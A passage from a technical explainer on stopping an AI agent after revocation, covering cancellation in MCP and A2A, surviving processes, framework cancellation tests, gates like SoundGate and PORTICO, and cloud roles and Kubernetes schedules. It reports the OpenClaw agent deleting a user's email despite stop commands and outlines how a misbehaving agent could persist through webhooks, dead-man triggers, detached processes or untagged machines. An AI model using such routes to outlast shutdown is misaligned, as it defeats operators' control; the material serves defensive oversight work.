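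Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban on forwarding tokens. A tool server may limit or monitor its clients' requests, and a client can bypass those controls if it can use its token directly at the billing service. Forwarding also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the billing service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of a request. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the token at the others.

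These are good reasons to keep the tokens separate, but the operator then has two issuers, each of which records only its own revocations. The issuer of the agent's token normally cannot revoke a token from the billing service's issuer. The billing token therefore stays valid unless a developer has linked the two, for example by making the tool server revoke its billing token when the agent loses access. That works well if only one agent uses the billing token, but if several agents share it, they all lose access.

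The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe can also exchange a user's token for an upstream one, so the user doesn't have to approve access again. The upstream token is derived from the user's, so it may still work after the original stops working.

### Work the server has already accepted

A tool server may check the agent's token only when a request arrives, even if the request starts work that continues for hours. In the billing example, the agent could have left behind:

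- a queued task, such as copying ten years of invoices, which waits until a worker program is free;
- a retry, which the server will attempt at 14:05 because the billing service was unavailable at 13:58;
- a synchronisation job, which copies new invoices to another database every hour;
- a webhook, a web address that the billing service calls whenever an invoice changes, prompting the tool server to copy it.

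All four can use the server's upstream credential, but they can stay active for different lengths of time after revocation. The queued task ends when a worker finishes it, and the retry ends when it succeeds or the server gives up. The synchronisation job and the webhook have no natural end, so they can continue until someone removes them or the upstream credential stops working.

Emptying the server's queue at 14:00 would remove the waiting task, but the hourly job could add another at 15:00. Zhu and Wang therefore would not certify that a queue has finished its work under the old authority if a trigger has been forgotten. The operator has to remove both the tasks and whatever creates them.

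### What cancellation promises in MCP

Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) announced an extension called Tasks, which handles long-running work in the July 2026 revision of MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server can answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result. The server must store the task durably before it replies, so the client can disconnect and ask for the result later. A task can have a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it, but the specification doesn't require the server to stop the work then.

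In the Model Context Protocol, a client asks a server to cancel a task by sending a request with the task's ID. The server must acknowledge the request with an empty reply, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may still be "working" after the acknowledgement, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that it will ever change to "cancelled". If the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect, the task may end as completed or failed.

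Breaking the connection cancels an ordinary call but not a task, because the server finished responding when it returned the task ID.

The operator should decide how to cancel the agent's tasks before revoking its token. On a server that requires authorisation, a cancellation needs a valid token like any other request, so the agent's software cannot cancel its tasks once the revocation takes effect. If a proxy controls the agent's traffic, the operator can block the agent's own requests there, send the cancellations with the agent's token, and then revoke it. Otherwise it is usually safer to revoke the token immediately and cancel the tasks through the server's administrative controls, if it has any.

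The operator also needs the task IDs, because the Tasks extension has commands for checking, updating and cancelling a task but none for listing tasks. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients save the IDs so they can resume after a crash, and an operator can use the same record to find the tasks.

### What cancellation promises between agents

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a standard way for one agent to hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the calling agent receives a task's ID and its changing status but doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The calling agent therefore can't inspect what the other agent has started.

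Under version 1.0 of the A2A specification, the server attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The two protocols compare as follows:

| | MCP Tasks | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Server's duty on receiving a cancellation | Acknowledge it | Attempt it |
| Reply if the request succeeds | An empty acknowledgement | The task with its updated status |
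| Guarantee that the work stops | None | None |
| How the client finds its tasks | From IDs it has saved | By asking the server for a list |

A2A has no command for cancelling all tasks at once, according to *Airlock* (2026), so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. The list includes only tasks the client is allowed to see. If the other agent has passed some of the work to a third agent, the operator may not be able to see the resulting task.

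An operator can get an error even when trying to cancel the right task. Ghumare describes an error for cancelling a task that has already ended. A server may also delete a cancelled task, so trying to cancel it again can return "task not found".

A2A also lets a client register a webhook for task updates. The registration lasts until the task is complete or someone deletes the registration. The updates can contain the task's output, and the remote agent sends them using credentials that the client supplied when it registered the address. A misbehaving agent could therefore keep receiving data after 14:00 at an address it chose earlier, without presenting its revoked token. Deleting the registration stops further updates but not the task.

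### Why an acknowledged cancellation is not proof

An acknowledgement shows that the server received the cancellation request, but the work stops only if the program doing it detects the cancellation and acts on it. *Nexus* (2026) tested this with a 12-stage task in which each stage waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The researchers requested cancellation after the third record. In 12 runs, the program checked for a cancellation before every write and stopped at three records, while in the other 12 runs it did not check and wrote all 12 records.

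A cancellation check works only when the program reaches it. If a tool server is waiting for the billing service to finish a ten-minute export, it may not check for a cancellation until the export is over. The billing service might continue the export even if the tool server stopped waiting.

Cancellation can also fail in the software that runs the agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that tools sometimes completed their actions after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This happened with tools running in a separate thread, a part of a program that can keep running after the rest stops waiting for it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes similar faults, where a failed cancellation leaves it unclear whether a tool is still running.

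In a local simulation by Zhu and Wang, a worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted an action it had scheduled earlier. The receiving service accepted the action in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. In two further runs, the researchers retired the old authority and put a fence at the receiving service. The worker still attempted the same kind of action, but the fence blocked it.

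A lack of further updates also doesn't show that the work has ended. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A cancellation command, tells clients to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but the work could continue without them. To find out whether the work has stopped, the operator has to check the service where the effects would appear.

### Elastic and Redpanda

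Products differ in how quickly they stop an agent's new calls. Elastic, which makes search software, lets outside AI applications use its tools through MCP. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes two levels of revocation. Revoking a connection removes one user's access through a particular application, though the user can approve it again. Revoking the client, which is the application's registration with Elastic, ends every user's connection through it and prevents them from reconnecting with that registration.

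Elastic says that after an operator revokes a client, the client's existing tokens "stop working at the next validation". If Elastic validates the token on each call, the agent's next call fails, but a call that Elastic has already accepted can continue. Elastic also warns that removing a user from their company's identity provider doesn't revoke that user's connections.

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, provides a gateway between agents and tools. Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* (2026) describes a command that revokes every refresh token the gateway has issued to a client, but access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, typically within minutes. With five minutes left on its token, an agent making 20 calls a second could make 6,000 more. Some of those calls could start tasks that continue after the token expires.

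Redpanda's command also makes everyone who uses the client sign in again, even if only one person's agent is misbehaving. An operator can limit the disruption by registering a separate client for each agent in advance.

Cancelling a task is a separate step from revoking credentials. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* (2026) describes the cancellation command as cooperative. If the task has already finished, the command returns the task's final status unchanged.

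### Shared and separate upstream accounts

The operator can stop more of the accepted work by revoking the upstream credential, because queued tasks and scheduled jobs need it for their next request to the service. This also interrupts any other work that uses the same credential.

| Who shares the upstream credential | Who loses access on revocation | Main cost of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
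| Everyone using the tool server | Everyone | The operator can't cut off one agent at the upstream service |
| One user's agents | All of that user's agents on the server | Each user has to approve access |
| One agent | That agent | Administrators have to manage a grant for every agent at every service |

Sharing a credential is common because it is simple to set up. The official tool servers for GitHub, the payment company Stripe and the monitoring product Grafana each take an upstream credential when they start (peteski22, 2025, *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*). Everyone using the same running copy of a server then acts under the same upstream identity. The upstream service's logs may not show which agent made a request, so the operator also needs the tool server's logs.

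Separate grants allow a more precise cutoff, but with 20 agents and 12 services, administrators might have to create, store, renew and revoke 240 of them. Some services also make separation difficult. Kumar and colleagues mention an automation product that accepts only a fixed API key. By contrast, they describe an analytics product that can create a short-lived key for each user, which limits sharing and how long a forgotten key stays valid.

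In Kumar and colleagues' design, a gateway checks that a user may use a shared account before it adds the account's credential to a call. An operator can therefore block one user without interrupting the others, provided that the revocation reaches the gateway. Before the company had a gateway, removing a departing employee's access meant contacting every tool server's team. The block applies only to new calls, so work that a tool server has already accepted can continue under the shared account.

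If the operator can't cancel that work, revoking the shared credential may be the only way to stop it, even though this causes an outage for everyone else. The operator then has to remove the agent's tasks, schedules and webhooks before giving the server a new credential, or the server could use it to resume the agent's work.

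## Does killing the agent's process stop what it started on the machine?

At 14:00, a background process that the agent started earlier is still copying files to the new cloud service. The cloud credentials the agent gave it work until 14:30 and are separate from the tokens the operator revoked, so it can keep copying for another half hour. Killing the agent's own process may not stop it, because the operating system runs the two independently.

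### When does a copied credential still work?

Credentials spread easily around a machine. Operators often supply them in environment variables, named text values that a program receives when it starts. Command-line tools save them in files so that users don't have to sign in each time. Cloud providers' software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programs use to call the providers' services, usually keep credentials in memory, and some also save them on disk. Any program the agent starts may receive or read these copies.

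Copies of a revoked token stop working, along with the original, at any resource that checks for revocation, so the operator doesn't have to find every copy. Copies still matter if the operator revoked a different credential, the resource doesn't check, or the process can obtain a replacement.

| What the background process holds | What happens after the operator revokes the agent's tokens at 14:00 |
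|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's access token, for a service that asks the issuer about each request | The service refuses it |
| A copy of the same token, for a service that validates self-contained tokens itself | It works until it expires |
| A copy of the agent's refresh token | The issuer refuses to renew it |
| Separate cloud credentials that expire at 14:30 | They work until 14:30 |
| Separate cloud credentials and a long-lived key for renewing them | The process can continue until someone disables the key, and then until its last credentials expire |

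SDKs often renew credentials automatically, so the operator needs to know where the process gets its credentials as well as when the current ones expire.

Deleting a credential file stops only the programs that try to open it afterwards. A program that has already read the file has its own copy in memory. On Linux, a program that has the file open can keep reading it after the deletion.

### Why child processes keep their credentials

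When one process starts another, the first is called the parent and the second the child. On Linux, the parent makes a near-duplicate of itself, which usually then loads a different program. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)*, the child inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables.

A child process gets a copy of its parent's environment variables when it starts, and later changes to the parent's variables don't affect that copy. If the agent's software deletes a cloud key from its own environment at 14:00, a child that started at 13:30 still has the key. By default, the child also passes the key on to any processes it starts.

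This happens in ordinary use, without any attempt to evade control. When an agent runs a shell command, the command runs in a child process and may start several more. The agent's software can limit the spread of credentials by giving each child only the environment variables it needs. But a child running under the same user account can usually still read the credential files in that user's home directory.

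A child can also outlive its parent, because Linux doesn't normally end a process when its parent ends. The Linux manual's *pid_namespaces(7)* explains that a process called init becomes the orphaned child's new parent. Some children then stop, for example because they fail when they try to send output to the missing parent. Others keep running, and developers often rely on this to continue a long task after they disconnect.

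### Killing a process, a group or a container

Suppose the agent's software runs as process 4100. It has started a shell command, process 4120, in the same process group, which is a set of processes that an operator can signal together. The background process that copies files, process 4155, has moved to its own group. All three run in one container.

| What the operator kills | What ends | What can continue |
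|---|---|---|
| Process 4100 | The agent's software | Processes 4120 and 4155 |
| Process group 4100 | Processes 4100 and 4120 | Process 4155 |
| The whole container | All three processes | Anything the agent started outside the container |

The usual command for stopping a single process or a process group is `kill`. According to GNU's *kill*, a positive number sends the signal to one process, while a number below −1 sends it to a whole group. A child process starts in its parent's group, but programs designed to run in the background routinely leave it, so killing the group can miss them.

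The `kill` command reports success if it sent the signal to at least one process for each number the operator gave. This doesn't show that every process in a group received the signal, or that any of them ended. The default signal, TERM, lets a program clean up before it exits, but a program can ignore TERM, unlike KILL.

Killing the container is more thorough. A container normally has its own PID namespace, which numbers its processes separately, starting with init. If init ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, according to the Linux manual. This includes process 4155, even if it has changed its group.

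This protection has to be in place before the agent starts. An agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop has no container to kill, and some containers share the host machine's PID namespace. An agent with permission to control the machine's container software could also have started a second container, which would keep running after the first one stops.

The operator also has to prevent restarts. Many systems automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly, and the new process may receive fresh copies of the same credentials. The agent might have added a task to the machine's scheduler, which would run it on schedule even after all the agent's processes were gone. Killing local processes also doesn't stop jobs that the agent has launched on other machines.

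### When the agent ignores typed commands

An operator needs access to the machine to kill a process, but many users control their agents only through a chat window. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, after connecting it to her inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that it began deleting her email, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

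Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes its screenshot. Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, another order to stop at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to delete her email. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. The instruction to wait was missing from the shortened version.

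OpenClaw's developers soon added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop, according to the software's release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). A phrase works only if it is the whole message. The change suggests that the software had previously passed Yue's commands to the model as ordinary text, so stopping depended on how the model responded.

### How frameworks handle cancellation

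Software can also cancel a run without going through the model. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that runs the model and its tools, and most frameworks let them cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested both controls and found tools acting after a cancellation.

The tests used no language model, because they concerned the framework's behaviour rather than the model's decisions. For each one, Khan wrote a minimal program with a tool that added an entry to a log, as a stand-in for an action such as sending an email. Khan then stopped the run while the tool was working and checked whether the entry still appeared. The tests looked for two kinds of failure:

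- A cancellation orphan is an effect that occurs after the caller has seen the run end as cancelled.
- A timeout zombie is an effect that occurs after the caller has received a report that the time limit expired.

The results depended on how the tool ran. Some tools run in a worker thread, which is a separate thread of the same process. Others are asynchronous, meaning they hand control back to the framework while they wait for something.

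| Framework | Cancelled during a worker-thread tool | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | Time limit reached during a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stopped | Asynchronous tools stopped; the framework refuses time limits on other tools |
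| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | The effect occurred, and only then did the caller get the timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

All five Python frameworks left an orphan when the tool ran in a worker thread. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, left one even with an asynchronous tool. Khan got the same results in at least three environments.

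The time limits varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline the ordinary way in Python. CrewAI avoided a zombie in the strict sense, but only because it kept the caller waiting until the tool finished. The OpenAI framework handled tools it couldn't interrupt in the safest way, by rejecting any time limit a developer tried to set on them.

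Khan's main finding was about a different control, pausing for a person's approval. In all five frameworks that can do this, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause.

### Why threads and promises keep going

Python can cancel an asynchronous tool because the tool repeatedly returns control to Python. The next time it does, Python raises an error inside the tool, which normally ends it before its next action.

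A worker thread has no such points, so it doesn't receive the cancellation error. Suppose a tool in a worker thread spends ten seconds preparing an email and then sends it. If the operator cancels the run after three seconds, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread keeps running and sends the email seven seconds later.

JavaScript represents unfinished work as a promise, an object that will eventually hold a result. A program can stop waiting for a promise but can't interrupt the work behind it. JavaScript has a standard signal for telling a task to stop, but the code doing the work has to check for it. In the LangGraph.js test, the framework acknowledged the signal, but the effect still occurred.

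Killing the framework's process ends any threads that cancelling the run left running, because a thread can't outlive its process. If one of those threads has already sent a request to another service, that request can still take effect.

Khan ranks orphans and zombies below the approval failures because each usually lets through only the effect already in progress. That effect can still be serious if a tool call runs a script that deletes thousands of records. The tests show that the failures are possible but not how common they are. Public bug reports provide some evidence that users encounter them. For example, one LlamaIndex user independently reported a workflow step that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

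### Does a more robust engine help?

Temporal, a widely used system for running long tasks reliably, records the result of each completed step so that it can resume after a crash without repeating finished work. Developers might expect such a system to handle cancellation better, so Khan ran comparable tests on it.

Temporal did not repeat a completed action, as guaranteed, even when Khan shut down the worker program and had a new one replay the task's history. But a step running in a worker thread still completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation, and a step that exceeded its time limit also completed its action late.

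The same step stopped without acting when it sent heartbeats, regular progress reports through which it could learn that the caller had cancelled. Temporal documents this behaviour, so Khan doesn't count it as a broken promise. An operator who runs an agent on Temporal still has to check that each long-running tool sends heartbeats and responds to cancellation.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan repaired the failures with SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. A short piece of code around each tool, called a wrapper, contacts the gate just before the tool acts:

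1. The wrapper sends the gate an identifier for the run and another for the action.
2. The gate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it.
3. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise it releases the action immediately.
4. The wrapper carries out the action only if the gate has released it.

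An orphaned thread can keep working, but the gate blocks its action because the run is over. This prevented the late effects in all six frameworks, with the same results across five repetitions for each. It also worked with Temporal.

In a test of ordinary customer-service tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes an agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Khan also proved that the gate's decision rules never release an action from a cancelled run. The proof covers a model of the gate rather than the program itself, but the model and the program gave identical results in 12 million randomised operations.

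If the gate is unavailable, the wrapper does not act, so a fault at the gate also halts the agent's legitimate work. The gate can save its decisions to disk. When Khan killed and restarted the gate in a test, it still blocked actions from the cancelled run.

The gate can't recall an action it has already released. The operator also has to cancel every run the agent has started, because the gate tracks each one separately.

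### Every effect must pass through the gate

The repair depends on complete mediation, meaning every action with an outside effect must go through the gate. A single tool without a wrapper can bypass the gate. The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python, but Khan acknowledges that the hard part is finding every tool that needs one. A background process that the agent starts from a shell could contact a cloud service without using any wrapped tool.

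The operating system can close this route. Khan placed tools in a restricted network environment where Linux refused every connection except those to the gate. A second version filtered connections by address and allowed only the gate's. Child processes normally inherit these restrictions, so they would also apply to the agent's background process. If someone forgets to wrap a tool, its call then fails with a visible error instead of going through unnoticed. Since the tools can't reach any outside service themselves, a program outside the restricted environment has to send the approved requests.

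Network restrictions don't cover actions that stay on the machine. For instance, a tool could write to a shared file that another program then acts on. Khan tested three such routes: writing to a file, using a local connection and sharing memory. All three worked until Khan applied a stricter profile, under which Linux blocked them. Neither the gate nor these restrictions protect against a tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system.

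### Agents that never hold the credential

A separate program can hold the credential and give the agent a handle, a reference that works only through that program, so the agent never has the credential to copy. If the agent copies the handle into a file or passes it to a child process, the copy stops working when the program stops accepting the handle.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, developed a system of this kind for coding agents, called PORTICO. Its purpose is to give an agent temporary access to a resource and end that access when the agent no longer needs it. Suppose an agent has to add a setting to one program file and make a matching change in a second:

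1. A written contract gives the agent access to the first file and lists the second as available on request.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues handles for reading and changing that file.
3. The agent uses the handles to make the change.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the temporary access. It removes the handles from the agent's list of options and rejects any later attempt to use them.

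Each handle is valid only for one task, one period of access, one resource and one kind of action. PORTICO keeps the record of valid handles itself, so the agent can't extend a handle by changing its text. Access closes after a trusted event, such as a test result or an authenticated instruction from a person, so the model can't keep it open by claiming that its work is unfinished.

To test the closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. The agents completed all ten tasks under both systems. When they later tried to reuse the temporary access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten.

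Another test covered six cases of changing files, altering a code repository's records and sending data over a network. In each case, a language model used a temporary handle once for its proper purpose and was then told to use it again after the access had closed. PORTICO blocked all six later actions, while the comparison system carried them all out.

The difference is expected, because the comparison system had no step that closes access. The tests confirm that the mechanism works, but don't estimate how often agents misuse old access. A third version showed the agent a broad range of options but checked each handle before acting, and it also blocked all six later actions. Refusing expired handles therefore matters more than hiding them from the model.

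### What handles cost and leave open

PORTICO's strict limits prevented some legitimate work. In one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. In further trials on real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 under PORTICO and in all 42 when access stayed open for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or included no way for the agent to regain it, and some models didn't request it again.

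Closing a temporary grant also doesn't stop the agent completely. The agent goes back to the access it had at the start of the task, so an operator who wants a full cutoff has to withdraw that access too. Anything the model has already read also remains available to it.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with one request at a time. If several requests run at once, the system has to recheck each handle immediately before the action. PORTICO also controls only the tools that go through it. If it lets the agent run a shell command that starts a background process, closing the handle doesn't end that process, and the operator still has to kill it.

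## Do jobs and machines the agent launched keep running?

The agent's batch job is still running at 14:00, on a virtual machine that the agent launched at a cloud provider at 13:10. The provider gives the machine its own credentials and renews them for as long as it runs, so the job doesn't depend on the agent's tokens or copies of them. Revoking those tokens therefore doesn't stop the job, and neither does killing every process on the agent's own machine.

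A workload identity is the identity under which a machine, container or job runs, separate from the identity of whoever launched it. Platforms provide these identities so that developers don't have to store passwords in their programs. A cloud function, a small program that the provider runs on request, gets its credentials much as a virtual machine does. GitHub creates a new token for each job in a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that tests and publishes code.

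### A virtual machine on AWS

On AWS, a workload identity is usually a role. Suppose an administrator has created a role called CopyWorker, which can read the company's customer files and write to its new storage. The agent uses the role as follows:

1. The agent asks EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, to launch a machine with the CopyWorker role. This is known as passing a role.
2. AWS checks that the agent may launch machines and may pass this role.
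3. EC2 obtains temporary credentials for CopyWorker and offers them at a local address that programs on the machine can reach.
4. The batch job collects the credentials and uses them for its requests to other AWS services.
5. EC2 supplies new credentials before the old ones expire.

AWS checks the agent's permissions only when the agent launches a machine. For most services, according to AWS, a user passes a role to the service once during setup, and the service can then assume it whenever needed. Revoking the agent's access after launch prevents it from launching another machine but doesn't affect the one already running.

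The expiry of a machine's credentials doesn't end the job's access. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so the job's access has no gap. The maximum session length that an administrator sets for a role doesn't apply to these credentials, according to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*. The job keeps its access until someone stops the machine or removes the role's permissions.

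A launched machine may also have more access than the agent that launched it. AWS gives the example of Alice, a user with no access to its storage service. If she can pass a service a role that does have access, that service can work with the stored files on her behalf.

### Taking the role away from a running machine

An operator might try to cut off the machine's access without shutting it down. Mogull (2023), in *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*, tested several ways of doing this, aiming to lock out a thief who had copied a machine's credentials while keeping the machine's own application working. An operator stopping an agent's job wants the application to fail, so some of the methods that fell short of Mogull's aim are useful here.

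The security company Uptycs tested what happens when an operator changes the machine's instance profile, the setting that links the machine to a role. The table combines both sets of results.

| What the operator does | What happens to the machine's access |
|---|---|
| Denies every action to the role | Requests fail for as long as the denial stays in place |
| Revokes the role's active sessions | Requests fail until the machine gets new credentials, which can take about six hours |
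| Removes the role from the instance profile | The old credentials can keep working for up to six hours |
| Replaces the role in the instance profile | The old credentials kept working for up to 54 minutes in the tests |
| Replaces the role and reboots the machine | The machine still had the old credentials after rebooting |

Revoking sessions interrupts the machine's access only temporarily, because one AWS service records the revocation and another supplies the machine's credentials. Mogull found that the machine keeps receiving the revoked credentials until they expire. The denial covers only sessions issued before the cutoff, so it doesn't apply to the next set of credentials. If the machine's first credentials date from 13:10 and last six hours, it loses access shortly after 14:00 and regains it around 19:10. A program that keeps retrying could then continue where it left off.

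Denying every action to the role is more reliable, because it also covers any new credentials the machine receives. However, many machines can share one role, and the denial affects them all. The denial also restricts only requests to AWS, so the machine keeps running and costing money. If it has already copied files, it can still send them elsewhere over the internet.

Mogull's preferred solution was to make the credentials work only inside the company's private network. That stops a thief outside the network from using them, but it doesn't stop a machine that the agent launched inside it.

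### A Job and a CronJob on Kubernetes

Suppose the agent instead used Kubernetes for the batch job. It would create a Job, a stored instruction to run a task until it succeeds. A Kubernetes program called a controller would carry out that instruction by creating a Pod, a set of one or more containers that run together. The Pod runs under a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the Pod receives a token that lasts one hour by default, and Kubernetes replaces the token before it expires.

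Kubernetes checks the agent's permissions when the agent creates the Job. After that, the controller and the Pod use their own identities, so revoking the agent's access doesn't affect either of them.

The agent could also have created a CronJob, which creates a new Job on a schedule. Although the agent lost its access at 14:00, an hourly CronJob would still start Jobs at 15:00, 16:00 and so on.

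Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains that a Job starts a new Pod if the first one fails or someone deletes it, so an operator who deletes the Pod will probably see another one appear. Taking away the service account's permissions may make the Pod fail, but by default Kubernetes retries a failing Job up to six times, waiting ten seconds before the first retry and doubling the wait each time. If the operator restores the permissions during this period, perhaps because another program needed them, the Job can resume.

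The operator should delete the Job itself, which also removes its Pods. By default, Kubernetes deletes the Job's record immediately and cleans up the Pods in the background, so the Job can disappear from the list while its Pods are still running. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes a "foreground" option that keeps the Job visible until its Pods have been deleted. Another option deletes the Job but not its Pods, so an operator who chooses it by mistake leaves the work running.

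A Pod also gets time to shut down cleanly, which is 30 seconds in Kubernetes' sample Job. A program that ignores the request to stop can keep working during that time.

Kubernetes has no separate command for revoking a Pod's token. Deleting the Pod makes Kubernetes reject the token, but an outside service that validates the token itself could accept a copy for up to an hour after the deletion. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* recommends that services check each token with Kubernetes instead.

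### What can start work later?

A CronJob is only one way for an agent to arrange future work. Each mechanism in the table can start new work without the agent's credentials.

| Mechanism | Example | How to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A CronJob copies new records every hour | Delete or suspend the CronJob |
| Event trigger | A cloud function runs whenever someone uploads a file | Remove the trigger |
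| Webhook | A build pipeline runs whenever someone changes the code | Delete the webhook or disable the pipeline |
| Controller | AWS replaces a machine that has stopped | Delete the group that the machine belongs to |

Event triggers and webhooks are easy to overlook because they may do nothing for days. A colleague who uploads a file the following week could unknowingly start the agent's function.

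Suspending a schedule is safer than leaving it active, but jobs can still run. Kubernetes' *CronJob* states that suspension doesn't affect Jobs that have already started. If the CronJob has no deadline for late starts, Kubernetes also starts missed Jobs immediately when someone lifts the suspension. An operator who suspends a CronJob during an investigation should therefore delete it or set a deadline before lifting the suspension.

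Automated controllers can replace a machine within minutes of an operator terminating it. An AWS Auto Scaling group, for example, keeps a chosen number of machines running. If an operator terminates one, the group launches a replacement with the same role unless the operator also lowers that number, according to AWS's *TerminateInstanceInAutoScalingGroup*. The group launches replacements through a service-linked role, so an operator can't prevent them by revoking sessions.

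Deleting the group sets its target to zero and terminates its machines. AWS's *Delete your Auto Scaling infrastructure* notes that this also deletes the logs and data stored on them, which an investigator may need. The operator can keep a machine by detaching it from the group first, but then has to stop it separately because it keeps running.

### Work that starts when the agent stops

Some work begins because the agent has stopped. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. This can serve a legitimate purpose, like starting a backup worker after a crash, but a misbehaving agent could use it to continue its work after a shutdown.

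A task that starts when the agent's signal stops is the opposite of Deochake's heartbeat design, in which sub-agents lose their access when the signal stops. If the agent sends the signal using its own token, revoking the token stops the signal and starts the task, even if the agent's process is still running. Lu therefore requires the operator to disable the task before stopping the agent. If other people depend on a service the agent runs, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

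Lu wrote this as part of a design for coordinated shutdown during AI evaluations. In these evaluations, researchers test what an agent can do and sometimes relax its safeguards on purpose. The test environment records everything each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When the test has to end, a shutdown controller uses this record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents must not be able to change the record or the controller.

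The controller also has to deal with saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings, because another agent could read them later and restart the work. If one already has, the controller may have to stop that agent's work too.

Lu doesn't report a test of the design, which depends on complete records. If some are missing, the controller can't tell exactly which tasks belong to the agent and may have to interrupt unrelated ones. An ordinary company is likely to have worse records than a test environment built for this purpose.

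### The order of shutdown

The behaviour of roles and controllers suggests the following order:

1. Disable any task that would start when the agent stops.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens, and disable the schedules, triggers and controllers it set up.
3. Stop the machines and jobs that are still running.
4. Revoke the sessions of the roles they used.

The agent's tokens are revoked early because the agent can create new work. The role's sessions are revoked last, when nothing can start a new one, so that the revocation covers every remaining credential, including any copied from a machine before it stopped.

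Suppose the batch job's machine belongs to an Auto Scaling group and the agent has also scheduled a new machine for 15:00. An operator who works in the reverse order could see this:

| Time | What the operator does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Revokes CopyWorker's sessions | The machine's requests to AWS begin to fail |
| 14:05 | Terminates the machine | The group launches a replacement |
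| 14:08 | Nothing | The replacement gets new credentials, which AWS accepts, and resumes copying |
| 14:20 | Deletes the group | AWS terminates the replacement, but copies of its credentials still work |
| 15:00 | Nothing | The schedule launches another machine with the CopyWorker role |

Each command succeeded, but the replacement had about 12 minutes of full access, and the job started again at 15:00. The operator would have to revoke the role's sessions again after removing the schedule and the last machine.

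In the recommended order, the first machine keeps its access while the operator looks for schedules and groups. If that machine is doing serious damage, the operator can start by denying every action to the CopyWorker role. The denial also covers replacement machines and tasks that start when the agent stops, if they use the same role. The operator has to keep it in place until the other steps are complete, which interrupts everyone else who uses the role.

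### Tracing launched work to the agent

To follow this order, the operator must first find what the agent launched. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, has no entry for passing a role, because that is a permission rather than a separate request. AWS advises administrators to check the log entry for the request that created the machine or function, which shows the role it received.

Searching for the agent's requests won't find machines that an Auto Scaling group launched later, because the agent didn't request them individually. Labeling cloud resources with an ownership tag, such as "owner: migration-agent", helps because an administrator can set a group's tags to carry over to each machine it launches. A misbehaving agent could leave tags out, so they are useful only if something other than the agent applies them or rejects launches without them.

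Kubernetes automatically records part of the chain. Each object that a controller creates has an owner reference, which gives the name and unique identifier of the object responsible for it. The operator can trace a suspicious Pod to the Job that owns it, and then to the CronJob that owns the Job.

These references link objects to each other but don't record which person or agent created the first one. They also can't point to an owner in another namespace, as Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes system with its own objects and service accounts. To learn who created the CronJob, the operator needs the audit log, which is available only if the administrators have turned it on.

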